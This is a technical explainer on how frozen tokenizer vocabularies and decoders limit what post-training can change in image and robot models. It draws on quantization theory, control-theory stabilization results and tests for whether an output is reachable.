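# What post-training can change when a model's output vocabulary is frozen

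## Frozen output vocabularies and what post-training changes

Many AI systems produce their output in two stages. A trainable upstream model emits a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a finite list called the output vocabulary. A separate decoder then turns that sequence into an image, speech or the motion of a robot arm. Developers usually build the vocabulary and the decoder first and then freeze them, so that later training doesn't alter them. Post-training is any training of the upstream model after its initial, general pretraining. When the decoder is frozen, post-training changes which tokens the model emits but not what the decoder turns them into.

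A model's reachable set is every output that at least one token sequence decodes to. When the vocabulary is frozen, post-training can change which outputs in this set the model produces, but it cannot add new ones. Upstream training therefore cannot fix a fault that comes from the vocabulary. This limit can also be useful, because post-training cannot introduce a harmful behaviour outside the set.

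Small text in images shows the problem. *InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the tokenizer of LlamaGen, an open image generator. The tokenizer turns images into tokens and back, and DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, which both reads and draws images, uses the same one. The test passed real images through the tokenizer at 512 by 512 pixels, without the generator, and text-recognition software then read 0.67% of the small words correctly. The images came from *TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that keeps only words the software can read in the originals. When the same images were only resized to 512 pixels, the software could still read 92.51% of the small words, so nearly all of the damage happens in the tokenizer.

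Whether more training could teach Janus-Pro to write depends on the size of the letters. Yue and colleagues also had generators draw paragraphs of up to 300 characters on a blank background, and scored how closely the recognized text matched the request. Janus-Pro scored 32.29%. A new generator with the same design and tokenizer scored 79.86% after training that included synthetic pictures of text and used a higher resolution (1,024 tokens per image instead of 576). A better tokenizer raised the score to 95.83%. The change in resolution makes it unclear how much of the first gain came from the training data, but much of the apparent inability to write disappeared without a new tokenizer. More training is unlikely to do the same for lettering as small as that on a distant shop sign, because the tokenizer preserves hardly any words of that size.

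### How tokens become an output

Take a generator that draws an image of 256 by 256 pixels as a grid of 16 by 16 tokens, an arrangement that Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, use as an example. The upstream model condenses the prompt and the tokens emitted so far into a vector h. Its output layer holds one vector wₖ for each of the K tokens in the vocabulary and gives each token the score wₖ·h. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

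p(k) = exp(wₖ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities. The model appends it to the sequence and repeats the step until all 256 places are full. The decoder then looks up each token's vector, or codeword, in a table called the codebook and renders the grid of codewords as pixels.

The upstream model in this design reads and predicts index numbers, not the codewords themselves. It has its own table, with one learned row per token. Token 5,021 might render as the edge of a leaf, but the number contains no information about that, so the model can learn it only from the sequences in which the token appears.

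Other systems follow the same scheme. *ActionCodec* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encodes a short burst of robot motion as 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and its decoder converts the tokens into motor commands. In a language model, the tokens are pieces of text, and the decoder does little more than join them.

### How builders train a tokenizer, and why they freeze it

A vector-quantized tokenizer has three trainable parts: an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder turns the input into a series of continuous vectors zᵢ. The quantizer replaces each of them with the nearest codeword, so that the token at position i is qᵢ = arg minₖ ‖zᵢ − cₖ‖². The decoder then tries to rebuild the input from the codewords alone. Dong and colleagues give the training loss in a very plain form, for a motion A and its reconstruction Â:

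L = ‖A − Â‖² + ‖sg[Z] − e‖² + ‖Z − sg[e]‖²

The first term is the reconstruction loss. Z stands for the encoder's outputs, e stands for the codewords nearest to them, and sg ("stop-gradient") means the bracketed value is treated as a constant during training. The second term therefore pulls the codewords towards the encoder's outputs, and the third pulls the encoder's outputs towards the codewords. Image tokenizers usually add a perceptual loss, which compares the original and the reconstruction in the feature space of a pretrained vision network, and an adversarial loss from a second network that learns to tell reconstructions from originals.

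Picking the nearest codeword is a discontinuous step, so it has no usable gradient. The common workaround is the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from the decoder's input back to the encoder's output as though the quantizer were absent. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (Chang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a side effect of this method. Only the codewords that the encoder picks receive updates, and the others may stay unused permanently. In the paper's comparison, an early tokenizer called VQGAN used only 5.9% of its 16,384 codewords. The decoder still produces an output for an unused codeword, but it has not been trained to render it.

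The tokenizer's training loss also determines what the tokens can express. Text covers few pixels, so a loss averaged over the whole image penalizes the tokenizer only slightly for failing to preserve it. Yue and colleagues added losses from text- and face-recognition networks, computed only on the regions that contain text or faces. The share of words of all sizes that were preserved rose from 30.89% to 53.05%. The number of tokens and codewords stayed the same, so the capacity in bits did too.

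Once the tokenizer reconstructs well, developers freeze it and train the upstream model on its tokens. The model then depends on each index keeping its meaning. If the codebook changes so that token 5,021, say, no longer renders as the edge of a leaf, what the model has learned about that token becomes wrong. *X-Omni* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps its image encoder and quantizer frozen through all later phases for "stability and consistency".

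Training both parts together from the start creates a different problem. The upstream model is usually trained to predict the next token, and a tokenizer trained on the same objective can make prediction easy by using only a few tokens. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let this happen in an experiment in *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer*. Prediction accuracy rose from 11.8% to 30.2%, while the share of the codebook in use fell from 99.8% to 51.8%. The images got worse, and their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, rose from 3.82 to 8.01. A similar naive run by Lin and colleagues ended at an FID of about 105.

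Both groups then made joint training work, Chu and colleagues by adding a loss on the decoded pixels, and Lin and colleagues by stopping the prediction loss from updating the tokenizer. *End-to-End Vision Tokenizer Tuning* (2025) reports gains of 2–6% over frozen tokenizers. Freezing is thus a convention that builders can drop while designing a system, but dropping it later is riskier. In *VA-π* (2025), Liao, He and colleagues trained the tokenizer of a finished LlamaGen model for another 10,000 steps, and the FID of its images worsened from 14.36 to 22.99.

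### Which weights post-training moves

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a smaller set of chosen examples and raises the probability of the tokens in them. When the examples are images, they first pass through the frozen encoder. A photograph with crisp small print therefore reaches the upstream model as tokens that decode to blurred print, and the model learns to produce those tokens.

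Preference optimization uses pairs of outputs for the same prompt, where a person or a scoring model has rated one output above the other. It raises the probability of the higher-rated token sequence relative to the other.

In reinforcement learning the model generates outputs of its own, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scoring token sequences more probable. Much work on images uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model draws a group of outputs, and output i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

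Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

which sets how strongly, and in which direction, training pushes its probability. Geng and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt, rendered them with a fixed decoder and scored the images for aesthetic quality, match with the prompt and accuracy of any text. *FocusDiff* (2025) describes a run that begins with supervised fine-tuning and then applies a variant of GRPO, with a reward model that answers questions about each image.

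All three methods update the upstream model's layers, its input table and, unless the developer freezes it, its output layer. They leave the codebook and the decoder unchanged. This is true even of reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on decoded pixels, because the gradient runs through the probabilities of the sampled tokens, not through the decoder.

### Four situations behind one symptom

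When a system still fails after post-training, the cause may be one of four problems that look similar from the outside. No setting of the upstream weights can fix the first three: no token sequence decodes to the wanted output, a frozen output layer cannot give the right tokens the wanted probabilities, or the decoder gives every output a fixed trait. In the fourth, the output is reachable but improbable or hard to learn, so more training may help.

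The most likely example of an unreachable output is a legible word in letters a few pixels high, from a generator that uses the LlamaGen tokenizer. A better decoder alone would probably not make such words legible. When Yue and colleagues applied their text and face losses only to the decoder in a smaller experiment, the share of words that stayed legible rose from 23.52% to 24.15%. Applying the same losses to the whole tokenizer raised it to 40.64%, so the original tokens evidently did not preserve the shapes of the letters.

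Wu and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both treat reconstruction quality as a ceiling on what a generator can achieve, which is slightly too strong. A failed reconstruction is good evidence that an output is unreachable, but not proof, because the encoder picks the nearest codeword at each position and some other sequence might decode to a more readable word. Even when the ceiling is high, a generator may not come near it. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training*, compared 11 tokenizers and found no clear correlation between reconstruction scores and the quality of generated images.

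A frozen output layer can prevent a token in the vocabulary from ever being the most likely one. For example, if the vector for "seven" lies exactly halfway between those for "six" and "eight", its score is always the average of theirs, so it can never be the single highest. A model that always picks the top-scoring token will then never write "seven", though random sampling might still produce it. This can happen because the hidden state h has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, which makes the output layer low-rank. Training the output layer as well can loosen this limit.

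Geng and colleagues' image generator, X-Omni, garbled text after supervised fine-tuning, but after 200 steps of reinforcement learning it rendered long passages well through the same fixed decoder. Legible text had been reachable but improbable. Liao and colleagues similarly improved LlamaGen's FID from 14.36 to 7.65 by training only the generator for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. They argue that pretraining optimizes the likelihood of tokens without evaluating the decoded pixels, so a generator can assign high probability to sequences that decode into poor images.

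An output that a model can reach may still be hard to learn. *STAGE* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard GRPO on image generators of this kind is unstable over long runs, with marginal gains and sometimes worse images.

Developers often have to guess which of these situations they face. *IDEAL* (2026) suggests post-training the generator to deal with malformed hands and faces, but attributes its tokenizer's poor handling of faces and text to training data with few examples of either. This explanation may be incomplete. When Wu and colleagues added 230,000 text-rich images to a tokenizer's training data, the share of surviving words rose only from 2.96% to 3.93%. A grid with twice as many tokens along each side reached 25.99% without the extra data.

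Resolution is a simple fixed trait. A decoder that renders every 16-by-16 grid of tokens at 256 by 256 pixels will do so whichever tokens it receives. Resizing the *TokBench* images to that size, even without a tokenizer, makes about 14% of the small words unreadable. To change a fixed trait, developers have to modify the decoder. Qiu and colleagues retrained a decoder while keeping the encoder and codebook frozen, and got better colours and finer detail from the same generator, with FID improving from 1.60 to 1.36.

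The reward curve of a training run may not reveal whether a word is unreachable or just rare. Suppose the reward is 1 for a legible word and 0 otherwise. If the word is unreachable, every output in a group scores 0, so no output beats the average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The curve looks just as flat for a reachable word that turns up once in a million samples, because only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 will contain it.

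## What quantization theory says about unreachable outputs

The vocabulary, the decoder and the permitted length of the token sequence alone determine whether an output is unreachable. Quantization theory describes the errors that arise when a finite set of values replaces a continuous range. Engineers developed much of it for digital signals and for controllers that communicate over slow links. It gives exact answers for simple systems, such as a single number or a state that doubles at every step, and bounds for harder ones.

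### The reachable set and the distortion floor

Let V be a vocabulary of K tokens, n the length of a sequence and g the frozen decoder. The reachable set is

R = { g(s) : s ∈ Vⁿ }

The set of reachable outputs, R, has at most Kⁿ members for a vocabulary of size K and sequences of length n, and fewer if several sequences decode to the same output. If the model can choose the sequence length, R also includes the outputs of sequences of every other permitted length. R does not depend on the upstream weights.

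Now let d(y, r) be the distortion between a target y and an output r. The distortion floor of y is its distance to the nearest reachable output:

δ(y) = min { d(y, r) : r ∈ R }

Whatever sequence S the model emits, g(S) belongs to R, so its distance from the target Y is at least δ(Y). Taking averages gives

E[ d(Y, g(S)) ] ≥ E[ δ(Y) ]

This proof holds for any weights, sampling method, training method or amount of data, and even for a model that is given the target as input. If the decoder adds random noise, the same argument works with each sequence's average distortion in place of d.

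A system's error is therefore the floor plus an excess, and post-training can reduce only the excess. If a robot's movements miss by 5 mm on average and the average floor is 1 mm, perfect training would remove 4 mm. The floor is hard to know in practice because nobody can search all Kⁿ sequences, and the encoder's reconstruction error is only an upper limit on it.

The floor also depends on what d measures. If d is average pixel error, a reachable image may be close to a photograph of a street even though its shop signs are illegible. For a robot putting a peg into a hole, a floor above zero in millimetres does not by itself show that the robot will fail. If d is instead 0 when the peg goes in and 1 when it does not, many slightly different motions count as perfect, and the floor can be 0 even if no token sequence decodes to the ideal motion.

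### Rounding a single number

When 256 tokens represent the midpoints of equal bins covering the range from −1 to 1, each bin has width Δ = 2/256 ≈ 0.0078, so the nearest midpoint is never more than Δ/2 ≈ 0.0039 from the target. If targets are spread evenly within each bin, the error e is equally likely to take any value between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. Its mean square is the integral of e² over that interval divided by Δ, or Δ²/12. The root-mean-square error is therefore Δ/√12 ≈ 0.0023.

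If −1 and 1 stand for movements of 5 cm in opposite directions, the largest error is about 0.2 mm and the root-mean-square error is about 0.1 mm. Errors of this size are harmless when a robot sets down a cup, but may be too large when it presses a pin into a hole with 0.05 mm of clearance.

None of the 256 midpoints is zero. The two nearest are −0.0039 and 0.0039, so a model with this vocabulary cannot command an arm to stay exactly where it is.

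Errors are much larger for targets outside the range. The highest midpoint is 0.996, so a target of 1.2 has an error of at least 0.204, about fifty times the greatest error inside the range. A designer could stretch the same 256 bins to cover −2 to 2, but every bin would then be twice as wide. The designer makes this tradeoff between range and resolution when building the vocabulary, and post-training cannot change it.

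### Covering several dimensions

A learned codebook usually quantizes whole vectors, not single numbers, and the number of dimensions then matters a great deal. Suppose every target in a d-dimensional region of volume W must lie within a distance ε of some codeword. Balls of radius ε around the K codewords must then cover the region. Each ball has volume c·εᵈ, where c depends only on d, so

K ≥ W / (c·εᵈ)

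Halving ε multiplies this minimum by 2ᵈ, so a robot command made of seven numbers needs 128 times as many codewords. A simple grid grows at the same rate, because cutting every side of a d-dimensional cube in half produces 2ᵈ smaller cubes and halves the greatest error. *Systems with Finite Communication Bandwidth Constraints—II* (Wong and Brockett, 1999) uses this subdivision in a proof about remote control.

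Larger codebooks therefore bring small gains. In eight dimensions, going from 2,048 codewords to 16,384, an eightfold increase, reduces the achievable error by only about 23%, because 8 raised to the power 1/8 is about 1.3. Using more tokens per command reduces error with far fewer added vocabulary entries. A model that uses one token for each of the seven numbers can halve the error by doubling its vocabulary from 256 to 512, though the number of possible commands still grows by a factor of 128. This is consistent with the large gain Wu and colleagues got from a finer grid of tokens.

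The exponent d is the dimension of the set of targets that matter, which can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 coordinates, and no practical codebook could cover every combination of them. Image tokenizers work because photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, and training places the codewords there. This keeps the average error low on typical images but gives no guarantee for an unusual one.

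### What capacity rules out

Information theory gives a limit that does not depend on any particular distance. Let X be what the output should convey, such as a text that the user wants in an image. Let S be the tokens and Y the finished output. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits that someone who sees Y learns about X. If the decoder receives nothing about X except the tokens, then

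I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;S) ≤ n·log₂K

The inequality on the left is the data-processing inequality. To prove it, write the information that S and Y jointly hold about X in two ways:

I(X;S) + I(X;Y|S) = I(X;Y) + I(X;S|Y)

Once S is known, Y gives no further information about X, so I(X;Y|S) is zero. Since I(X;S|Y) cannot be negative, the inequality follows. The limit on the right is the capacity, because n tokens from a vocabulary of K can form only Kⁿ sequences. If the decoder also receives the prompt, a reference image or a camera feed, information can bypass the tokens and the bound no longer holds in this form.

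A 16-by-16 grid of tokens from a codebook of 16,384 holds at most 256 × 14 = 3,584 bits. A string of 1,000 random characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, needs about 4,755 bits. No decoder could render every such string legibly from that grid, because there are more strings than possible grids. Ordinary English is far more predictable than random letters, so a well-designed code might still fit most real texts of that length.

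A capacity bound restricts behaviour only when the task needs more bits than the bound allows. A string of 300 random characters needs about 1,430 bits, well below the bound of 3,584, so the bound does not prevent the system from writing it. The system may still fail because the codewords may not look like letters, and Yue and colleagues achieved their gains without adding capacity.

The data-processing inequality also applies to the difference between two models. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) uses a version for total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Passing both distributions through the same function cannot increase this distance. If post-training shifts a model's distribution over token sequences by 0.05 for some prompt and the decoder is frozen, the probability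 of any kind of output can change by at most five percentage points.

### When actions repeat

A robot acts repeatedly, unlike an image generator that produces one output and stops, so each error changes the situation in which the robot chooses its next action. If deviations naturally shrink, small errors stay small. For example, if each step retains 90% of the previous deviation and adds 0.2 mm, the total never exceeds 2 mm. If deviations instead double at each step, an initial error of 0.2 mm exceeds 5 cm after eight steps unless something corrects it.

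The simplest unstable case has a single number x as its state:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

With a vocabulary of three actions, −D, 0 and D, a controller can keep the state within D/2 of zero forever. Doubling a state x in that interval gives a value between −D and D. If the doubled value is above D/2, the controller chooses −D, which brings it back into the interval. If it is below −D/2, the controller chooses D for the same reason, and otherwise it chooses 0.

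No controller can hold the state in a narrower interval around zero. Suppose the interval runs from −c to c, where c is less than D/2, and the state is just above c/2. Doing nothing would take the state just above c. The action −D would take it to about c − D, which is below −c, and the action D would push it further up. Picasso and Bicchi (2005) prove general versions of both results in *Control Synthesis for Practical Stabilization of Quantized Linear Systems*. Unlike most work in the field, theirs treats the set of actions as given, which makes it the closest match to a frozen decoder.

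The spacing of the actions determines how precisely a controller can hold the state, and the largest action determines how far from zero the state can be and still recover. If the largest action is D, a state x above D keeps growing, because 2x − D is greater than x. A wider range of actions also speeds up recovery. By Picasso and Bicchi's formula, a controller with actions at every multiple of D needs actions up to 20D to bring any state within 10D of zero into the D/2 band in one step, 14D to do it in two steps and 11D in four. If the largest action is 10D, a state of exactly 10D never gets closer to zero.

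Keeping the state near zero is also easier than making it settle at zero. Close to zero, either non-zero action would push the state further out, so a state that is settling must eventually receive only the action 0. The state then doubles at every step unless it is exactly zero, so a starting point can settle only if some finite series of actions brings it to exactly zero. Working backwards from zero shows that every such point has the form mD/2ᵀ, where m is an integer and T is the number of steps. The set of these points is countably infinite, so a starting point drawn at random from the interval has zero probability of being one of them.

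For example, a state of D/4 doubles to D/2, then to D, and the action −D brings it to zero. A state of D/3 alternates between D/3 and −D/3 forever.

Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, found a related limit for controllers that see only a rounded measurement of the state. No strategy makes every trajectory of an unstable system approach zero, although some can keep trajectories very close to zero for a long time if the system is not too unstable. With ordinary linear feedback, the motion becomes chaotic. This can happen because small differences in the starting state grow. Under the three-action controller, two starting points a millionth of D apart follow visibly different paths after about 20 doublings.

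Chaos also limits the use of the figure Δ/√12, which assumes that rounding errors are evenly spread. Engineers often also treat the errors as independent noise. Delchamps found that the long-run behaviour differs substantially from what such an analysis predicts.

A similar limit appears in systems with many dimensions. *Quantized control via locational optimization* analyses feedback of the form u = K·q(x), where q(x) is the rounded state. It tracks an energy-like function of the state whose rate of change is at most

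−|x|² + 2|x|·|PBKe|

Here e is the rounding error, and P, B and K are matrices that describe the system and its controller. The expression is guaranteed to be negative only while |x| is greater than 2|PBKe|. The feedback therefore works almost as if there were no rounding when the system is far from the target, but that guarantee no longer holds close to it.

### Why the data-rate theorems allow more

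A well-known group of results in control theory appears to contradict these limits. Data-rate theorems give the smallest amount of information per step with which a controller can stabilize an unstable system. For a fully known system, Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, state the condition as

log₂N > log₂|λ|

where N is the number of symbols available at each step and λ is the product of the system's unstable growth factors. With a growth factor of 2, three symbols are enough. The three-action vocabulary has three symbols as well, yet it cannot bring the state closer than D/2 and keep it there.

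In a data-rate theorem, the meanings of the three symbols change from step to step, whereas in the other case they are fixed. Each symbol identifies which part of an interval contains the state. Suppose the state lies in a known interval of width w. One of three symbols narrows this to w/3, and the system's own growth then stretches it to 2w/3. After ten steps, the interval is 1.7% of its original width. The controller scales its correction to the width of the interval, so the same symbol leads to a smaller action at each step. Okano and Ishii note that the quantizer's scale must shrink towards zero for the system to stabilize.

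This kind of adaptation is common in the literature. Liberzon and Nešić (2007), in *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems with quantized state measurements*, use a quantizer with finitely many values that zooms out when a disturbance carries the state away and zooms in as the state returns. *Data-driven control of linear systems using quantized data* (2026) keeps the number of cells fixed but shrinks their range exponentially, and the state converges to zero.

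A frozen decoder that maps each token to a fixed action cannot rescale its outputs according to earlier tokens. Even if the upstream model uses the full history to choose a token, the token for D still produces D. A builder could include a rescaling rule in the decoder before freezing it, and the rule would still work afterward. Post-training cannot add the rule to a decoder that was frozen without it.

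Wong and Brockett study control systems without memory, in which a codebook translates each received codeword into a control action and the controller responds only to the latest message. Such a system cannot bring an unstable state to rest, which they attribute to the delay between measurement and control, but it may keep the state inside a chosen region. In one dimension, this is possible exactly when the factor by which the state grows, over the time needed to send one symbol each way, does not exceed the number of symbols. Their definition of containment lets the engineer choose new coding and control rules for each size of region, but a frozen codebook fixes that size.

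Random disturbances make the range of the vocabulary more important. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) considers a state that grows by a factor a and receives a disturbance at each step. If a is less than 2 and no disturbance exceeds B, a controller that knows only the sign of the state can keep it within B/(1 − a/2) of zero. For a = 1.5 and B = 1, the limit is 4, and a vocabulary of two tokens, the fixed actions −3 and 3, can keep this unstable system within it indefinitely.

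That success depends on the bound on disturbances. In the same example, a state pushed beyond 6 grows by more per step than an action of 3 can remove. If disturbances have no upper limit, one will eventually push the state that far, and Kostina and colleagues cite a proof that every time-invariant quantizer with a fixed number of levels fails in this way. Their own controller avoids this failure by occasionally testing whether the state is still in range and searching ever larger intervals when it is not. It needs ⌊a⌋ + 1 symbols per step, which they prove is the minimum, and must be able to take actions of any size.

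### Reaching an average that no token gives

A model can sometimes get around a coarse vocabulary by mixing tokens. With the 256 bins above, it cannot output 0.002, but if it chooses 0.0039 about 76% of the time and −0.0039 otherwise, the average is 0.002. This is called dithering. In digital audio and imaging, engineers usually do it by adding a little noise before rounding, so that a value between two levels sometimes rounds up and sometimes down, and the results average to the original value.

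Post-training can teach a model to produce a mixture of tokens, since it adjusts token probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1. A model that always picks its most probable token would lose the mixture unless it learned to alternate between tokens based on what it had already emitted.

The distortion floor still applies to each output. Dithering makes individual outputs worse. For the target 0.002, it raises the root-mean-square error from 0.0019 with the nearest token to about 0.0034. Dithering helps only when something later in the system averages the outputs. If a heavy arm responds to the mean of 100 commands, the relevant output is that mean, and two tokens can produce 101 different means, spaced a hundredth of the original bin width apart. The reachable set is larger because the output now consists of 100 commands instead of one.

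Averaging does not help when each output must be right by itself, since two wrong letters do not average to the right one. It also does not help in the doubling system, where a deviation grows before later actions can cancel it. The state that alternates between D/3 and −D/3 averages exactly zero but is always D/3 away from zero. The D/2 limit applies to every sequence of actions, including alternating ones.

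### Imitating an expert with quantized actions

Many robot models learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning from an expert's demonstrations. Cao and Xie analyse this method when the expert's continuous actions pass through a quantizer before training. The learner trains on n demonstrations of H steps each, and every step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Regret is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. The quantization error ε is the distance between the expert's actions and their quantized versions, averaged over the situations the expert encounters.

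For an expert whose quantized actions are random, Cao and Xie prove that with probability at least 1 − α

regret ≲ H·√(log(|Π|/α)/n) + H²·ε

Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers, and ≲ omits constant factors. More demonstrations shrink the term containing n but do not change H²·ε.

The bound contains H² because small deviations can compound. A quantized action moves the system off the expert's path by an amount of order ε. In that slightly different state, the learner may choose a different action, with an extra probability also of order ε. Over H steps, the chance of at least one such departure is of order H·ε, and a departure may reduce the reward by up to H, which gives a bound of order H²·ε. The total reward cannot exceed H, so with constants of 1 the bound is uninformative once H passes 1/ε, which is 256 steps for ε = 0.0039.

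The bound assumes that the system is strongly stable, meaning that the effect of a changed action on later states fades exponentially, whatever the policy does. A robot that must keep balancing would violate this assumption, as would the doubling system. If the system is unstable enough, the guarantee can become arbitrarily weak. The bound also assumes that the policies are smooth, so that nearby states lead to similar probabilities over actions. Finally, the reward must not change abruptly with the state or the action, and the set of policies must include the quantized expert.

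A deterministic expert breaks the smoothness condition, because its token jumps whenever the intended action crosses a bin edge. Cao and Xie therefore use a looser condition that allows jumps of a few multiples of ε. Uniform binning satisfies it, since the error is at most ε for every action. If the expert's action also changes slowly enough with the state, the H² term disappears.

One advantage of quantization is that the learner can match such an expert exactly, because the right action can have a positive probability when there are finitely many tokens. A model that spreads its probability smoothly over continuous actions gives zero probability to any exact value, which makes the usual guarantees for likelihood training useless.

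Part of the error in the H² term can be avoided while keeping the same decoder and vocabulary. Cao and Xie also train a model that predicts the next state. At run time the learner starts from the real initial state, plans a whole sequence of actions inside this predictive model and then carries out the plan. The bound on its regret contains H·ε instead of H²·ε and does not require smoothness. However, the predictive model has to be accurate over H steps, and the learner does not react to anything that happens while it carries out the plan.

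They also prove a lower bound. For any imitation method in a broad class that learns from quantized demonstrations, there is some stable task with a deterministic expert on which the expected regret is at least of order

H·(1/n + ε)

For random experts, 1/√n replaces 1/n, and the proof shows that regret of this order occurs with probability at least 1/8. The ε term comes from two experts whose actions differ by ε but fall into the same bin. Their quantized demonstrations are identical, so the learner behaves the same way after training on either set. Because the two experts' tasks reward different actions, the learner must incur regret on at least one.

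The learner in this proof fails because the demonstrations lack information it needs, even though it may output any continuous action. Reinforcement learning uses rewards, so the proof does not apply to it. A frozen vocabulary imposes a separate limit, which follows from the distortion floor. If each step's reward is 1 minus the distance from the ideal action, every policy limited to that vocabulary loses at least the floor at each step, and at least H times the average floor over a run of H steps.

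Cao and Xie prove that a learned quantizer can have an average error of order ε on the expert's data and still cause regret of order H, which means losing a fixed share of the reward at every step. More demonstrations do not help, because the result holds even when the learner copies the quantized expert perfectly.

The example that proves this is a well-behaved system with state x and action u. The next state is 0.2x + 0.3u, and the expert's action is arctan(x), which brings the state quickly towards zero. The quantizer is accurate to within a few multiples of ε almost everywhere. Close to zero, its small error pushes the state into a narrow interval just above zero. There it outputs 1 instead of a value near 0, which sends the state to about 0.3. In another narrow interval around 0.3, it outputs about −0.2 instead of 0.29, which returns the state to the interval just above zero, and the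 cycle repeats forever.

The expert almost never visits these two intervals, so the large errors there barely affect the average error. But the quantized policy enters the loop from at least about half of all starting points, and then loses roughly three quarters of the available reward at each step. Adding a little random noise to the system weakens the effect but does not remove it. Uniform binning prevents such loops because it limits the error for every action, not just the average error. Cao and Xie therefore prefer it to learned quantizers for imitation, and cite robot experiments in which a binning-based tokenizer did better than learned ones.

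All of these theorems concern imitation, which matters for post-training. In the loop, the quantizer assigns the wrong token in the two intervals, but the vocabulary also contains nearly correct tokens, those for the expert's actions in neighbouring states. The distortion floor is therefore low. Supervised fine-tuning on quantized demonstrations would keep teaching the wrong token because the quantizer supplies the labels, but reinforcement learning could in principle discover the better one from the reward.

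## How to test whether a behaviour is out of reach

A quantizer that picks a bad token, as in Cao and Xie's loop, looks the same from the outside as a vocabulary with no good token. A developer can tell such cases apart with four tests, starting with the easiest.

| Test | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip: encode the target, decode it and measure the loss | The target is reachable | The encoder may have picked poor tokens |
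| Direct search for the tokens that decode closest to the target | The target is reachable | The search may have missed good tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the tokens found | The upstream model can produce those tokens | The cause may be a frozen output layer or poor training |
| Reinforcement learning on the decoded output | The model can learn the behaviour from a reward | Rewards may be too rare, or training unstable |

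### The round-trip test

The developer encodes an example of the wanted output, decodes the tokens and measures how far the result is from the example. If the distance is within the chosen tolerance, the example is reachable, because the test has produced a token sequence that decodes to it within that tolerance. The upstream model may still never produce that sequence, but neither the vocabulary nor the decoder prevents it from doing so.

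A failed round trip does not prove that a behaviour is out of reach, because the encoder may not choose the best token. Suppose a decoder can output 0, 0.5 or 1, and the encoder sends the target 0.45 to the token for 0. The round trip has an error of 0.45, although the token for 0.5 would have given an error of 0.05.

Most behaviours also have many acceptable outputs. A word can be legible in many fonts and positions, so one legible picture of it shows that the behaviour is within reach, but one failed picture is only weak evidence that it isn't. *TokBench* provides stronger evidence by testing many images. The equivalent test for a robot is to tokenize a successful policy's actions and replay them.

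Real encoders often produce worse tokens than the best available. Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026), in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, froze twelve released image tokenizers and searched for tokens that reconstruct each image better than the encoder's do. Reconstruction improved for at least 99.7% of the images. The average gain in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, was between 0.9 and 1.9 decibels, or about 19% to 35% less squared error. In a photograph of chimpanzees, LlamaGen's usual tokens distorted one animal's eye and mouth, but different tokens kept their shape.

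The encoder misses these tokens because it picks the nearest codeword at each position separately, while the decoder combines all positions. For example, suppose the decoder adds two numbers and the only codewords are 0 and 1. For the target 0.8, the encoder outputs 0.4 and 0.4. Each rounds to 0, so the decoder outputs 0. The tokens for 1 and 0 would have given 1, which is much closer to the target.

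Kubaty and colleagues describe the general case with an approximation. Let z be the encoder's output and q the codewords, each written as one long vector. Near z, the reconstruction loss is roughly

ℓ(q) ≈ constant + ½(q − t)ᵀH(q − t), where t = z − H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss at z, and the matrix H describes how sensitive the decoded image is to changes in each direction. Nearest-codeword lookup picks the codeword nearest to z instead of t, and it weights all directions equally. It also ignores the entries of H that link different positions. With LlamaGen's tokenizer, the search changed 64% of the tokens, and about a third of the total improvement came from patches whose own token stayed the same.

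### Searching for better tokens

A direct search looks for the sequence s that minimizes the distance d(y, g(s)), where y is the target and g is the frozen decoder, instead of accepting the encoder's choice of s. If the search starts from the encoder's tokens and keeps the best result so far, it cannot do worse than the round trip.

Kubaty and colleagues feed the decoder a weighted mixture of the 16 nearest codewords at each position. Gradient steps adjust the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, while a falling temperature gradually concentrates the weight on one codeword. The search then keeps only the codeword with the largest weight at each position. Simpler methods also help. With 50 passes through the decoder, a search using the straight-through estimator achieved 81% of the mixture method's gain.

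Researchers can also search for a behaviour without a target image. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) used a tokenizer called TiTok, which represents an image as 32 tokens from a codebook of 4,096. They could find the single replacement token that changed an image most by trying all 4,096. The 32 positions together allow more than 10¹¹⁵ sequences, so they used gradients to find tokens whose decoded image matched a text description, as scored by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. This produced realistic pictures in about seven seconds each, without a trained generator.

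The same method failed with the tokenizer of MaskGIT, an image generator that uses a larger, two-dimensional grid of tokens. The results were often spatially incoherent, with an FID of 34.3 against 15.1 for TiTok. MaskGIT itself produces coherent images with that tokenizer, so such images were reachable, but the search did not find them.

A developer can measure this weakness by testing the search on images that some token sequence is known to produce. They decode a token sequence into an image, hide the tokens, and run the search from a different starting point to try to match the image. If the search often fails on these test images, its failure on the real target is only weak evidence that no suitable tokens exist. If it nearly always succeeds, a failure on the real target is good evidence, although the real target may be harder to match than the test images.

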